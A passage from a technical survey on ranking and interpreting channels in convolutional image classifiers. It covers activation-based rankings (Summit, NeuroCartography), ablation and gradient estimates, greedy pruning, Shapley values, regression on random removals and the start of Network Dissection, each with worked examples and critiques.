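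The last application was a modified ResNet-18 that predicts levels of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, from street photographs of London. It outputs a single number instead of class scores. Casacuberta and colleagues ran PCACE on 300 images from the most polluted tenth of the city, where both the true and the predicted levels exceeded 84 micrograms per cubic metre. The second-ranked channel in the first layer, channel 45, responded to trees, even very small ones, while the two lowest-ranked channels did not. The network had learned from ImageNet, which has no "tree" class, before its training on London streets.

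The researchers conclude that trees are a strong predictor of pollution. But a first-layer filter in the standard ResNet-18 covers only 7×7 pixels, too few to recognize a tree, so channel 45 more likely responds to a colour or fine texture that is common in foliage. The ranking also covers only highly polluted places, and it would have to include clean streets to show which channels distinguish them from polluted ones.

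### Counting top channels and connecting them

Summit, the system by Hohman and colleagues, ranks channels by counting images instead of averaging responses. For every image and layer, it takes each channel's maximum activation and divides it by the sum of these maximums to get the channel's share of the total. It then records channels, starting with the largest share, until their shares add up to 3%. A channel's importance for a class is the number of images of that class for which Summit recorded it.

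The number of channels the method records for each image depends on how evenly the responses are spread. If all 512 channels in a layer responded equally, each would have a share of just under 0.2%, so 15 would fit within the 3% limit. If the two largest shares were 2% and 1.5%, only the largest would fit. Hohman and colleagues also considered recording a fixed number of channels for each image, but this would include weak channels when one channel dominates and leave out strong ones when many respond similarly.

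Counting limits the effect of a single unusual image. In the four-image example, a response of 20 to one image was enough to rank channel C first by maximum. With counting, that response would add only one to the channel's count. However, the count does not show how far ahead of the others a channel was.

A list of channels does not show how the network combines them, so Summit also scores connections. It measures the influence of incoming channel $c$ on channel $k$ by the largest value that $c$ contributes to filter $k$'s sum at any position:

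$$L_{c\to k}=\max_{y,x}\,(W_{k,c}*a_c)(y,x)$$

where $*$ stands for sliding the kernel $W_{k,c}$ across the map $a_c$. For each image and each channel $k$, the system records the five incoming channels with the most influence, and then counts over the images of the class as before.

This measure doesn't account for inhibition or cancellation. A channel that only suppresses another never produces a large positive value, so inhibitory connections don't get into the top five, although the absence of a feature can also be evidence. If one channel contributes 8 at a position where another contributes −8, the sum is zero, but the first contribution still counts as strong. Later methods use gradients to estimate how much a connection affects the output.

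The system now has a graph of a few thousand channels joined by a few hundred thousand connections, far too many to display. To choose a small part of it, Hohman and colleagues use *personalized PageRank*, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who moves from channel to channel, taking connections with high counts more often. From time to time the walker jumps to a new channel, with a preference for those that the class activates most. A channel's PageRank value is the share of time that the walker spends there:

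$$r_j=(1-d)\,s_j+d\sum_i r_i\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the probability of landing on channel $j$ after a jump, $w_{ij}$ is the count for the connection from $i$ to $j$, and $d$ is the probability of following a connection instead of jumping, commonly 0.85. A channel can get a high value because many images of the class activate it, because strongly activated channels connect to it, or both. After 100 rounds of updating the values, Summit builds an *attribution graph* for the class by keeping the highest-valued channels in each layer until they account for 7.5% of that layer's total.

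The PageRank step takes about 30 seconds per class. On a workstation with eight graphics processors, Hohman and colleagues produced the graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in under 24 hours. A single class takes a few minutes on one processor.

Their best-known example is the graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately. The early layers of the graph contain many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Detectors for fish and scales first appear in layer mixed4d, in the middle of the network, and they respond to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. One intermediate channel responds to hands holding a fish. The researchers found that most of the training photographs of tench show a person holding up the fish, presumably after catching it.

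The comparison class is the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people do not normally hold. Its graph has no detectors for people and few for parts of fish. Most of the channels detect textures such as stripes and quills, until a channel for orange fish in water appears near the output.

The tench graph led the researchers to a real peculiarity of the data that had not shown up in accuracy figures. It is less certain that the network needs the hands to recognize a tench. The graph links person and fish detectors to the channel for hands holding fish, which suggests that later layers use those detectors, but that channel would respond to these photographs even if the class score ignored it. Testing the network on photographs of tench without hands, or ablating the hand channels, would settle the question more directly.

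The counts can also be used to compare classes. Each class has a list of counts for every layer, and classes with similar lists activate similar channels. In the early layers, "horsecart" resembles machines such as harvesters and snowplows. In the middle layers it is closest to animals such as bison and oxen, and in the last layer it is close to machines again. The graphs for black bears and brown bears share many channels in the middle of the network and separate towards the output, where some channels respond to black fur and others to brown. Channels that appear in only one of the graphs are better candidates for explaining how the network tells the two bears apart than the highest-ranked channels in either.

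### Grouping channels that respond to the same patches

A short list of top-ranked channels can fill up with near-copies. If a network has ten detectors for dog faces, all ten may rank at the top for a breed of dog, and a person who studies them learns the same thing from each. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) extended Summit by grouping channels from the same layer before displaying them. In layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, for example, channels 460 and 483 both respond to dog faces and are grouped together.

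The procedure first looks for channels that prefer the same images. For each channel it takes the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, with the highest maximum activation. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the sets for channels $i$ and $j$, their similarity is

$$\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

This measure, called Jaccard similarity, is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. If two channels have 200 images each and share 36 of them, their similarity is 36/364, or about 0.1.

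A layer with 1,024 channels has 523,776 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the number of channels. To avoid comparing them all, Park and colleagues use *hashing*, which assigns each channel to buckets by a quick calculation on its set of images. They chose a calculation that sends similar sets to the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones. If the similarity is $s$, the probability that two channels meet in at least one bucket is

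$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

where $b$ is the number of attempts and $r$ is the number of values that must agree in each attempt. With their settings of $b=2000$ and $r=3$, channels that share 36 of 200 images have a chance of about 86% of meeting. For channels that share only 10 images, it is about 3%.

Cars and roads often appear in the same photographs, so a car detector and a road detector can end up in the same group. A second stage tends to separate them by comparing where in the image the channels respond. It samples up to 100 images from those that the group's members prefer, marks every map position with a value above zero, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the marked areas. This stage also uses hashing, but with $b=20$ and $r=15$, which requires much closer agreement. Two maps with a similarity of 0.8 have a 51% chance of sharing a bucket, compared with less than 0.1% for two maps with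 a similarity of 0.5.

The grouping is looser than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Channels need to share a bucket for only one of the sampled images, so a single photograph in which two features coincide can group them. And since any value above zero counts as a response, two channels that respond weakly almost everywhere will overlap almost completely. Park and colleagues report that the groups represented coherent concepts in a large evaluation with human participants, so most groups are presumably not accidental.

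To rank the groups for a class, the system counts how often each channel is among the five most activated in its layer, then averages the counts of each group's top members, up to ten. The average favours small groups with uniformly high counts. For example, a group with one member at 500 and nine at 100 scores 140, so it ranks below a group whose only channel has a count of 200.

Park and colleagues also train a list of numbers for every channel in the network, which they use to place the channels on a two-dimensional map where those that often respond to the same images lie close together. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) describes an alternative that takes less computation. It represents each channel by its maximum activation on every test image and uses PCA to reduce these lists to two dimensions. Both maps give each channel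 only one position, even if the channel is polysemantic. *NeurFlow* (2025) therefore first splits the features that each channel responds to into separate sets, then groups those sets instead of whole channels.

### Looking for channels that separate classes

All these counts and averages describe how channels respond to one class. ChannelExplorer compares classes directly. A researcher loads a few images from each of several classes, and the tool shows a grid with a row for every channel and a column for every image. A channel that responds to all the tiger sharks and to nothing else appears as a dark stripe under "tiger shark". To bring such channels to the top, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues sort the rows by

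$$\zeta_k=\sum_{u<v}\lVert \mathbf{s}_{k,u}-\mathbf{s}_{k,v}\rVert$$

where $\mathbf{s}_{k,u}$ is the list of channel $k$'s pooled responses to the images of class $u$, and the double bars denote the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists. They also tried sorting by the variance of the responses and by the size of the filter's weights, but the distance between classes brought the most stripes to the top of the last layer.

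If the first two images in the four-image example belonged to one class and the last two to another, channel A would score zero on this measure, channel B 2.8 and channel C 20. The measure removes channels that respond equally to everything, but it still gives higher scores to channels with large values, and C ranks first because of a single image.

The distance also depends on the order of the images, which is arbitrary, because it compares the first image of one class with the first image of the other, the second with the second, and so on. If a channel gives 0 and 10 for one class and 10 and 0 for the other, the distance is 14.1, but swapping the two images in one class makes it zero. Dividing the difference between the class means by the spread within the classes would avoid both this problem and the dependence on scale.

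Despite these weaknesses, the ranking was sensible at the bottom. In mixed10, the last such layer of InceptionV3, the lowest-ranked channels responded to the border or a corner of the image regardless of what it showed. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues then removed channels from this layer and measured performance on 50,000 validation images. With up to 74% of the channels removed, mean average precision, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, went from 0.500 to 0.498, within the variation between repeated runs.

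This is weaker support for the ranking than it appears. The layer has 2,048 channels in the published architecture, so the network worked about as well with some 530 of them, and a layer with that many spare channels might also tolerate losing many chosen at random. The paper describes removing channels in descending order of importance, but the argument only makes sense if the least important channels went first. It compares the result with two standard pruning methods that preserved similar performance after removing 40% of a layer's weights, but those were applied to VGG-16 rather than InceptionV3.

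In a user study, nine graduate students viewed five images from each of five classes and picked out channels that seemed to respond wrongly. All of them chose channels from the bottom half of the ranking, and removing those channels left performance unchanged. The students could evidently read the display, but since most of the layer was dispensable, the unchanged performance is weak evidence that they had found the right channels. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also warn that a channel with no value for the selected classes may be useful for others, which is a serious limitation when someone picks five classes out of 1,000.

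### Channels that score high for the wrong reasons

Some channels respond to nearly every image, so they rank high for nearly every class. Using Summit, Hohman and colleagues found five of them in the first two mixed layers of InceptionV1. One, channel 67 of mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image. The researchers confirmed that the five channels respond regardless of class by checking more than 100 classes by hand and all 1,000 by computer. They then excluded these channels and generated every graph again. Channels that detect the image border are probably common in convolutional networks, because most layers pad their input with zeros, which creates an artificial edge around every image.

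Excluding such channels by hand works only after somebody has noticed them. A more systematic method is to compare how often each channel is among the top channels for the class with how often it is for images in general. A channel that is among the top channels for 95% of tench photographs and 94% of all photographs is hardly specific to tench. One that is among them for 40% of tench photographs and 2% of all photographs is a much better candidate, although a ranking by plain counts would put it far below the first.

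Differences in scale cause a similar problem. If channel B's responses in the four-image example were 100 times larger, B would rank first by mean and by maximum but carry the same information. In networks with batch normalization, the size of a channel's raw output is partly arbitrary, and typical values also differ between layers. The top of a network-wide ranking by mean activation may therefore contain mostly channels from the layer with the largest values. Summit avoids this by computing shares within each layer, dividing the counts by the largest count in the layer before running PageRank, and selecting channels from each layer separately.

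Ranking within layers does not correct for channels that usually have large values compared with others in their layer. To correct for this, one can subtract each channel's average over a broad set of images and divide by its standard deviation, the typical size of its fluctuations. For example, a channel that averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5 and gives 52 for the class of interest has a standardized response of 0.4. A channel that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and gives 3 for the same class has a standardized response of 4.

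Correlations do not depend on scale, but they are still hard to compare between layers. In VGG-16, the highest PCACE value for "Egyptian cat" was below 0.32 in the first convolutional layer and above 0.65 in one of the last. Casacuberta and colleagues think the values are consistent enough to compare channels across layers, and suggest a combined ranking as future work. Such a ranking would probably contain mostly late channels. Late channels are only a few steps from the class score, so their responses track it more closely, but they may do so by passing on what earlier channels detected.

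A channel can also correlate with the output without influencing it, as the snow detector showed earlier. Keeping the content of the image fixed might reduce this problem. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, made 50 copies of a single photograph, multiplied each pixel by a random number close to 1, and correlated each channel's activation with the network's output across the copies. They also tried a score called activation precision, which discards weakly responding channels and favours those whose activations vary least between copies, on the grounds that a good feature should change little when slight noise is added. This score would rank channel A highest in the example, because its activation is constant.

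They tested the scores on a VGG-16 network that distinguishes photographs with people from those without. For each score, they selected the top five channels in each of several layers, found the image patches those channels responded to, and trained a second, smaller network to recognize people from the patches alone. The table gives the second network's accuracy.

| Score used to select channels | Top 5 patches | Top 20 patches |
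|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 0.734 | 0.862 |
| Variance of activations | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| Sum of weights | 0.607 | 0.703 |
| Variance of weights | 0.787 | 0.948 |
| Correlation with output | 0.705 | 0.931 |
| Activation precision | 0.940 | 0.901 |

With five patches, correlation did slightly worse than adding up the activations. With 20 patches it did better, but the variance of the weights, which requires no images, did better still. The averages come from only five test images, so small differences mean little. The test measures whether the patches contain evidence of a person, not whether the network uses the channels that found them.

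Lengerich and colleagues say that correlation selects channels with a large influence on the output, but they did not check this by removing channels. Noise in the pixels changes all the channels at once, including those that later layers ignore, so an ignored channel can still correlate with the output even when the content of the image is fixed.

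## Ranking channels by what happens when they are removed

In a ranking by ablation, a channel's score is the amount by which its removal lowers the output:

$$\Delta_k=F-F_{-k}$$

Here $F$ is any number measured on the network, such as a class score or the accuracy on a set of images, and $F_{-k}$ is the same number with channel $k$ replaced. A large positive $\Delta_k$ means the output depended on the channel, and a negative value means the network does better without it.

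Suppose, as a simple example, that the score for "dog" depends on three channels:

$$F=\min(1,\,a+b)+0.2\,c$$

Channels $a$ and $b$ both detect snouts, and $c$ detects fur. In one photograph all three respond with 1, so the score is 1.2. The snout term of the score is capped at 1, and either $a$ or $b$ alone is enough to reach the cap, so setting just one of them to zero changes nothing. Setting $c$ to zero lowers the score by 0.2. A ranking by single removals therefore puts the fur detector first and gives both snout detectors zero, even though removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the score by 1, five times as much as removing $c$.

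### What to put in the channel's place

The simplest replacement is zero. An ordinary feature detector outputs zero wherever its feature is absent, so later layers were trained with zero as a common input from it. But some channels never output values near zero, such as channel A in the earlier example, which gave 10 for every image. If the kernel connecting channel A to a filter in the next layer has weights that sum to 0.5, zero ablation lowers that filter's sum by 5 at every position, which may be enough to switch the filter off. Accuracy could then fall even though channel A carried no information about the image. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, noting that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

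*Mean ablation* instead sets the channel to its average over a reference set of images. This correctly changes nothing for channel A. But a detector that gives 20 for 5% of images and 0 for the rest has a mean of 1, so mean ablation gives the next layer a weak signal of the feature for every image. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation when they removed growing numbers of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found the reverse in a language model. Zero ablation did so much damage that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance.

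*Resample ablation* replaces the channel's map with its map from another, randomly chosen image, so every replacement is one the channel really produces. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice. It also disturbs the network more than replacing the values with their mean. If a channel's values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a value is typically $\sigma$ away from the mean but $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ away from another independent value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested resampling on the 12 blocks of an image classifier. Resampling did more damage than the study's main ablation in seven blocks and less in none, but the two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Blocks are much larger than channels, so the agreement may be weaker for channels.

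Mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resampling averages the effects, and the results can differ considerably. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are each 1 for half of the reference images and 0 for the other half. Replacing both with their mean of 0.5 leaves $a+b$ at 1, so the score doesn't fall. Drawing each from a separate image makes both 0 a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 0.25. Replacing both with zero gives a loss of 1.

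The ranking also depends on the reference set. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across that set. If the set contains only one class, a channel that responds equally to every image looks unimportant, as it does when using correlation within one class.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component with a constant chosen to keep the network's loss as low as possible. On the data used to choose it, this constant raises the loss no more than zero or the mean would. The measured damage is therefore less likely to come from an unsuitable constant, but each channel requires an extra optimization.

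### Estimating all the removals from one gradient

Removing each of the 5,488 channels in InceptionV1's nine mixed layers, one at a time, and testing on 1,000 images takes about 5.5 million forward passes. At 1,000 images per second, that is an hour and a half, or somewhat less if each pass restarts from the layer with the missing channel. Testing all 26,560 filters in ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take 15 days. Testing every pair of channels in InceptionV1 on the 1,000 images would take about 15 billion passes, or nearly half a year, and would still miss groups of three interchangeable channels.

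Gradients offer a shortcut. If every activation in channel $k$ changes by a small amount $\delta_k(y,x)$, the output changes by approximately

$$\sum_{y,x}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k(y,x)}\,\delta_k(y,x)$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Setting the channel to zero means a change of $-a_k(y,x)$ at every position, so the estimated loss is

$$\Delta_k\approx\sum_{y,x}a_k(y,x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k(y,x)}$$

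Mean ablation uses $a_k(y,x)-\bar a_k(y,x)$ in place of $a_k(y,x)$, where the bar denotes the average over the reference images. The forward pass gives the activations, and a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivatives for every channel in every layer. A thousand images then need 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes instead of 5.5 million forward passes. The same method also scores individual kernels, which helps with tracing connections.

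*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) introduced a pruning criterion based on this expansion. The criterion outperformed weight size and activation size for pruning large networks adapted to recognize bird and flower species.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as a channel is reduced to zero, which is often false. In the dog example, $a+b$ is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a small change in either channel has no effect. Both gradients are zero, and the scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0, 0 and 0.2, the same as with single removals. The estimate can also be wrong where single removals work. If $a$ were 1.5 and $b$ were 0, removing $a$ would lower the output by 1, but its gradient would still be zero. The estimate can be too high when a later filter has a threshold. If the output were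 $\max(0,\,a-1)$ and $a$ were 1.5, the estimate would be 1.5, although the output itself would be only 0.5.

Researchers have measured these errors mainly in language models, where they call the gradient estimate *attribution patching*. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the true effects of replacing activations and found a fairly weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the second-order term of the expansion, which depends on how quickly the gradient changes, and corrects for it with one additional calculation. That correction would not help with the snout detectors, because the output is flat beyond the limit of 1 and the second-order term is also zero there.

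Another approach uses the gradient only for a first selection. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) adds exact measurements to the gradient estimates. *AtP* (2024) selects the components with high estimates, then replaces random subsets of the rest to bound how large the missed effects could be. In the dog example, replacing a subset that contained both $a$ and $b$ would reveal the missing effect of 1. In a network with thousands of channels, a random subset is unlikely to contain both members of a particular pair unless it is large.

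One can also measure the average slope between a channel's current response and zero, instead of the slope at a single point. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes Ablation-CAM, a method for drawing heat maps, in this way. The method sets each channel to zero in turn and divides the resulting drop in the class score by the size of the channel's response. For $a=1.5$ and $b=0$, this slope is $1/1.5$, or 0.67, while the gradient is zero. However, the method again requires one forward pass per channel.

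*Integrated gradients* is a compromise that averages the gradient over several points between a baseline and the actual values. With a baseline of zero and all channels scaled up together, the formula is

$$\text{IG}_k=a_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(t\,a)}{\partial a_k}\,dt$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and $t\,a$ means that all the channels have the fraction $t$ of their actual values. In the dog example, the gradient for $a$ is 1 until $t$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so $a$ scores 0.5, and so does $b$. The score for $c$ is 0.2, and the three add up to the output of 1.2.

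In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed each ResNet-50 channel's contribution to the highest class score for all 50,000 validation images. They used integrated gradients with ten steps because they considered a gradient taken at a single point too noisy. In every layer, fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations. Some strongly active channels lowered the score, so ranking channels by activation would misrepresent their role.

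The researchers then grouped channels that contributed together, picked the group most correlated with each class and removed its top channels. When they did the same with groups based on activations, they had to remove more channels before the network stopped recognizing the class. For "black widow", removing about 2% of channels using the contribution groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This is good evidence for choosing channels by contribution instead of activation, but it does not show how exact ablation would have compared with the gradient method.

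### Removing the least useful channel again and again

Another way to handle duplicates is to recompute the scores after each removal. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, score filter $i$ in layer $L$ by its *classification accuracy reduction*, or CAR:

$$\text{CAR}(i,L)=\text{Acc}(N)-\text{Acc}(N_{-i,L})$$

where $N$ is the network and $N_{-i,L}$ is the network without that filter. They delete the filter with the lowest index, compute the index again for all the others in the layer, and continue.

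When the index is the loss in score, $a$ and $b$ both get zero in the first round of the dog example, so we remove one of them, say $a$. In the second round, removing $b$ would lower the score by 1 and removing $c$ by only 0.2, so we remove $c$ and keep $b$. The arbitrary choice in the first round therefore decides which of the two duplicate snout detectors ranks at the top and which at the bottom, so this ranking suits pruning better than explanation.

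Abbasi-Asl and Yu applied the method to AlexNet, which has 96 filters in its first layer and 256 in its second. Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded to colour. The longer 2021 journal version, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, reports 15 instead of 17 for the first layer. The researchers conclude that shape often matters more than colour for recognizing objects.

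That conclusion is plausible but hard to draw from the order of removal. In the original AlexNet, roughly half of the first-layer filters are colour-specific, so about 10 of the first 20 removed would be colour filters by chance. The excess over 10 could mean that colour is unimportant, or that the colour filters duplicate one another. To separate these explanations, one could remove all the colour filters together and compare the damage with that from removing an equal number of shape filters.

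The results for the second layer support the idea that the method finds duplicates. By retraining the network as they went, Abbasi-Asl and Yu could delete 103 of the 256 filters before accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. They had sorted the filters by eye into groups that responded to similar patterns, and the method tended to leave at least one filter in each group. It deleted none of the eight filters for diagonal patterns and only one of the nine for curves. In the third layer, it deleted four of the eight filters for dog heads.

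Different scores can select different filters and preserve accuracy about equally well. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, CAR and a score based on outgoing weights gave similar accuracy. But when each was used to select eight of the 20 first-layer filters to keep, only four filters were in both sets, and about three would be expected by chance. So if a network stays accurate after pruning, that doesn't prove the remaining filters are the important ones.

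A channel can also score low because of the network's design. Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed every filter from one layer in a ResNet-50 block, which disabled a whole branch of the block. Accuracy fell by less than 15% because the shortcut around the branch still carried information forward.

Compressing AlexNet's first layer took 72 hours on one graphics processor, or 14 hours when the researchers deleted five filters at a time. They acknowledge that greedy removal probably doesn't find the best set of filters, since finding it would require searching all possible subsets.

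They also computed the index separately for each class and labeled each filter by the classes that depend on it most. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer mattered most for classes such as "steel arch bridge" and "soup bowl", and the image patches that activated it most strongly showed smooth elliptical curves. Another mattered most for long musical instruments such as oboes. The labels came from removing filters rather than from their activations, so it is reassuring that they agree with the patches, but the researchers show this for only three filters. Accuracy is also a coarse measure for a single class, because it doesn't detect a removal that lowers the class score without changing the network's answer.

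### Sharing the credit among channels

Removing a single channel measures what it adds when all the others are present, but one can also measure what it contributes when nearly everything else is missing. To score a filter for pruning, *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) silences all the weights into the network's final layer except those that come from that filter. In the dog example, $a$ alone produces a score of 1, $b$ alone 1, and $c$ alone 0.2. The snout detectors now rank first, but the three values add up to 2.2, which is more than the score being explained.

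The *Shapley value* averages over every situation between these extremes. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For channel $i$ it is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $n$ is the number of channels, $S$ runs over all subsets that do not contain $i$, and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ are working. The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the subsets of each size, so that all sizes have equal weight.

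Equivalently, a channel's Shapley value is the improvement it brings when it is switched on, averaged over all orders of switching on the channels. Channel $a$ brings an improvement of 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before $b$ and adds nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The value of $b$ is also 0.5, and $c$ always adds 0.2.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
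| Single removal | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Channel on its own | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Shapley values are the only way to divide the total among the channels that satisfies three conditions. A channel that never makes a difference gets zero, and two channels that are interchangeable in every subset get equal values. If two performance measures are added together, each channel's value for the combined measure is the sum of its values for the two.

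Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 filters before its final layer. The number of subsets has more than 5,000 digits, so they estimated the values by sampling:

1. Put the filters in a random order and remove them one by one, replacing each with its mean output. Credit each filter with the drop in accuracy that follows its removal.
2. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and credit all the remaining filters with zero for that order. In Inception-v3, removing a random 10% of the filters was enough to break the network, so this saves about nine tenths of the work.
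3. Repeat with new orders, and keep a range of plausible values for every filter. Continue sampling only those filters whose range still includes the 100th-highest value, because the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100.

The third step is a form of *multi-armed bandit* algorithm, which concentrates its trials where they are most informative. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it needed about 9% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. For Inception-v3, the whole calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 rounds, most with fewer than 1,500 removals. That comes to around 4.5 million evaluations of the network on 128 images each, but they give the total as 45 million.

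Very few filters were critical. Removing the top 10 reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The top 100 were more common in the early layers, where the highest-ranked filters responded to simple properties such as white versus black or vertical stripes versus smooth surfaces. Everything later in the network depends on such filters, so ranking by overall accuracy is better for finding filters the network needs than for explaining a particular answer.

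To find filters for a single class, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on that class as $V$ and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 filters for "zebra" or "dumbbell" sharply reduced recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. One zebra filter responded to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responded to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include them.

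For the four classes shown in the paper, removing filters by Shapley value was more effective overall at reducing accuracy than removing them by weight size, response size or the damage from single removals. Ranking by *conductance*, which extends integrated gradients to units inside the network, required removing twice as many filters to reduce overall accuracy to chance. For "carousel", removing the top 10 filters by conductance reduced accuracy to 64%, compared with 20% for Shapley values. With only 25 test images per class, this is the difference between 16 and five correct answers. The test also suits Neuron Shapley, because its values are calculated from how accuracy changes when filters are removed, which is also what the test measures.

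Shapley values handle duplicates less well than the dog example suggests. Suppose that a network stops working once a random 10% of its filters are gone. A filter without a substitute earns credit if it is removed before that point, which happens in 10% of the removal orders. A filter with one perfect substitute earns credit only if the substitute has already been removed, which happens in 0.5% of them. It therefore gets a twentieth as much credit, rather than half as in the example. Exact Shapley values would show the same effect, so early stopping does not cause it. In a fragile network, channels that their peers can replace, like those Safaai and colleagues describe, may still rank low.

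The method is useful for debugging because $V$ can measure a specific behaviour. Ghorbani and Zou used it on a SqueezeNet that classified faces as male or female and was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces raised accuracy for Black women to 81.9% without retraining. In Inception-v3, they looked for filters that make the network easier to fool with tiny changes to the image. Removing 16 of them cut the success of the original attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the removal could still design a new attack. The ranking of filters by their effect on these attacks had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy, so filters that are important for one behaviour may not be important for another.

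### Learning channel weights from random removals

Random removals can also serve as data for a regression. Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, switch off random sets of channels in one layer and record what happens to the network's predictions. They then look for weights that predict the result from the channels that remain. To build each altered network, they draw the number of open channels at random and then choose which ones to leave open. For class $c$, the weights $w_c$ minimize

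$$\frac12\sum_n h(d_n)\sum_s f^c(X_s)\bigl[w_c z_{s,n}-g^c(X_s,d_n)\bigr]^2+\lambda\lVert w_c\rVert_1$$

Here $d_n$ lists which channels are on in altered network $n$, and $z_{s,n}$ contains each channel's average activation for image $X_s$, or zero if the channel is off. The altered network's prediction for the class is $g^c$. The original network's prediction is $f^c$, which gives more weight to images that clearly belong to the class. The factor $h(d_n)$ gives more weight to networks with few channels missing. The last term penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and produces a short list.

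If all eight combinations of on and off count equally in the dog example and there is no penalty, the weights are 0.625 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.325 for $c$. A strong enough penalty removes $c$ first and keeps both snout detectors. But if the regression uses only the intact network and the three networks with one channel missing, $c$ has the largest weight, at 0.63 compared with 0.43 for $a$ and $b$. The choice of $h$ can therefore reverse the ranking. The more $h$ concentrates on nearly intact networks, the more the method shares the weakness of single removals.

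Cui and colleagues ran about 100 altered networks for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, or over a hundred million runs for one layer of VGG-16. In the last convolutional layer, only a small subset of channels had substantial weights for any one class. The bullfrog and tree frog classes shared some important channels, while the tree frog and zebra classes shared hardly any.

To evaluate the weights, the researchers multiplied each channel's map by its weight, added up the results, and drew a box around the brightest region to locate the object. The error rate was 51.5%, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM, which derives channel weights from the gradients for a single image. Both figures include the 30.1% of images that the network misclassified. This shows that the weights favour channels that respond in the right place, but removing those channels would give stronger evidence of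 their importance.

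## Searching for channels by concept

All the rankings so far need a class, a set of example images or some other output to measure. They help little in finding out whether a network has a channel for watermarks, because a classifier has no watermark score and few people have a collection of watermarked photographs ready. Another approach is to have a program describe every channel once and then search the descriptions.

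### Comparing channels with labelled regions

The first system to label the channels of whole networks automatically relied on photographs that people had annotated in detail. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several such collections into a dataset called Broden, which marks the pixels that belong to each object, part, material or colour. Labels for textures and kinds of scene apply to the whole image. The method treats a channel as a possible detector for each of 1,197 concepts and measures how good a detector it would be:

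1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's maps.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the area where the channel reaches the threshold.
4. For every concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled. This ratio is the *intersection over union*, the same quantity as the Jaccard similarity that NeuroCartography uses to group channels.
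5. Keep the concept with the highest ratio, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

For channel $k$ and concept $c$, the ratio is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

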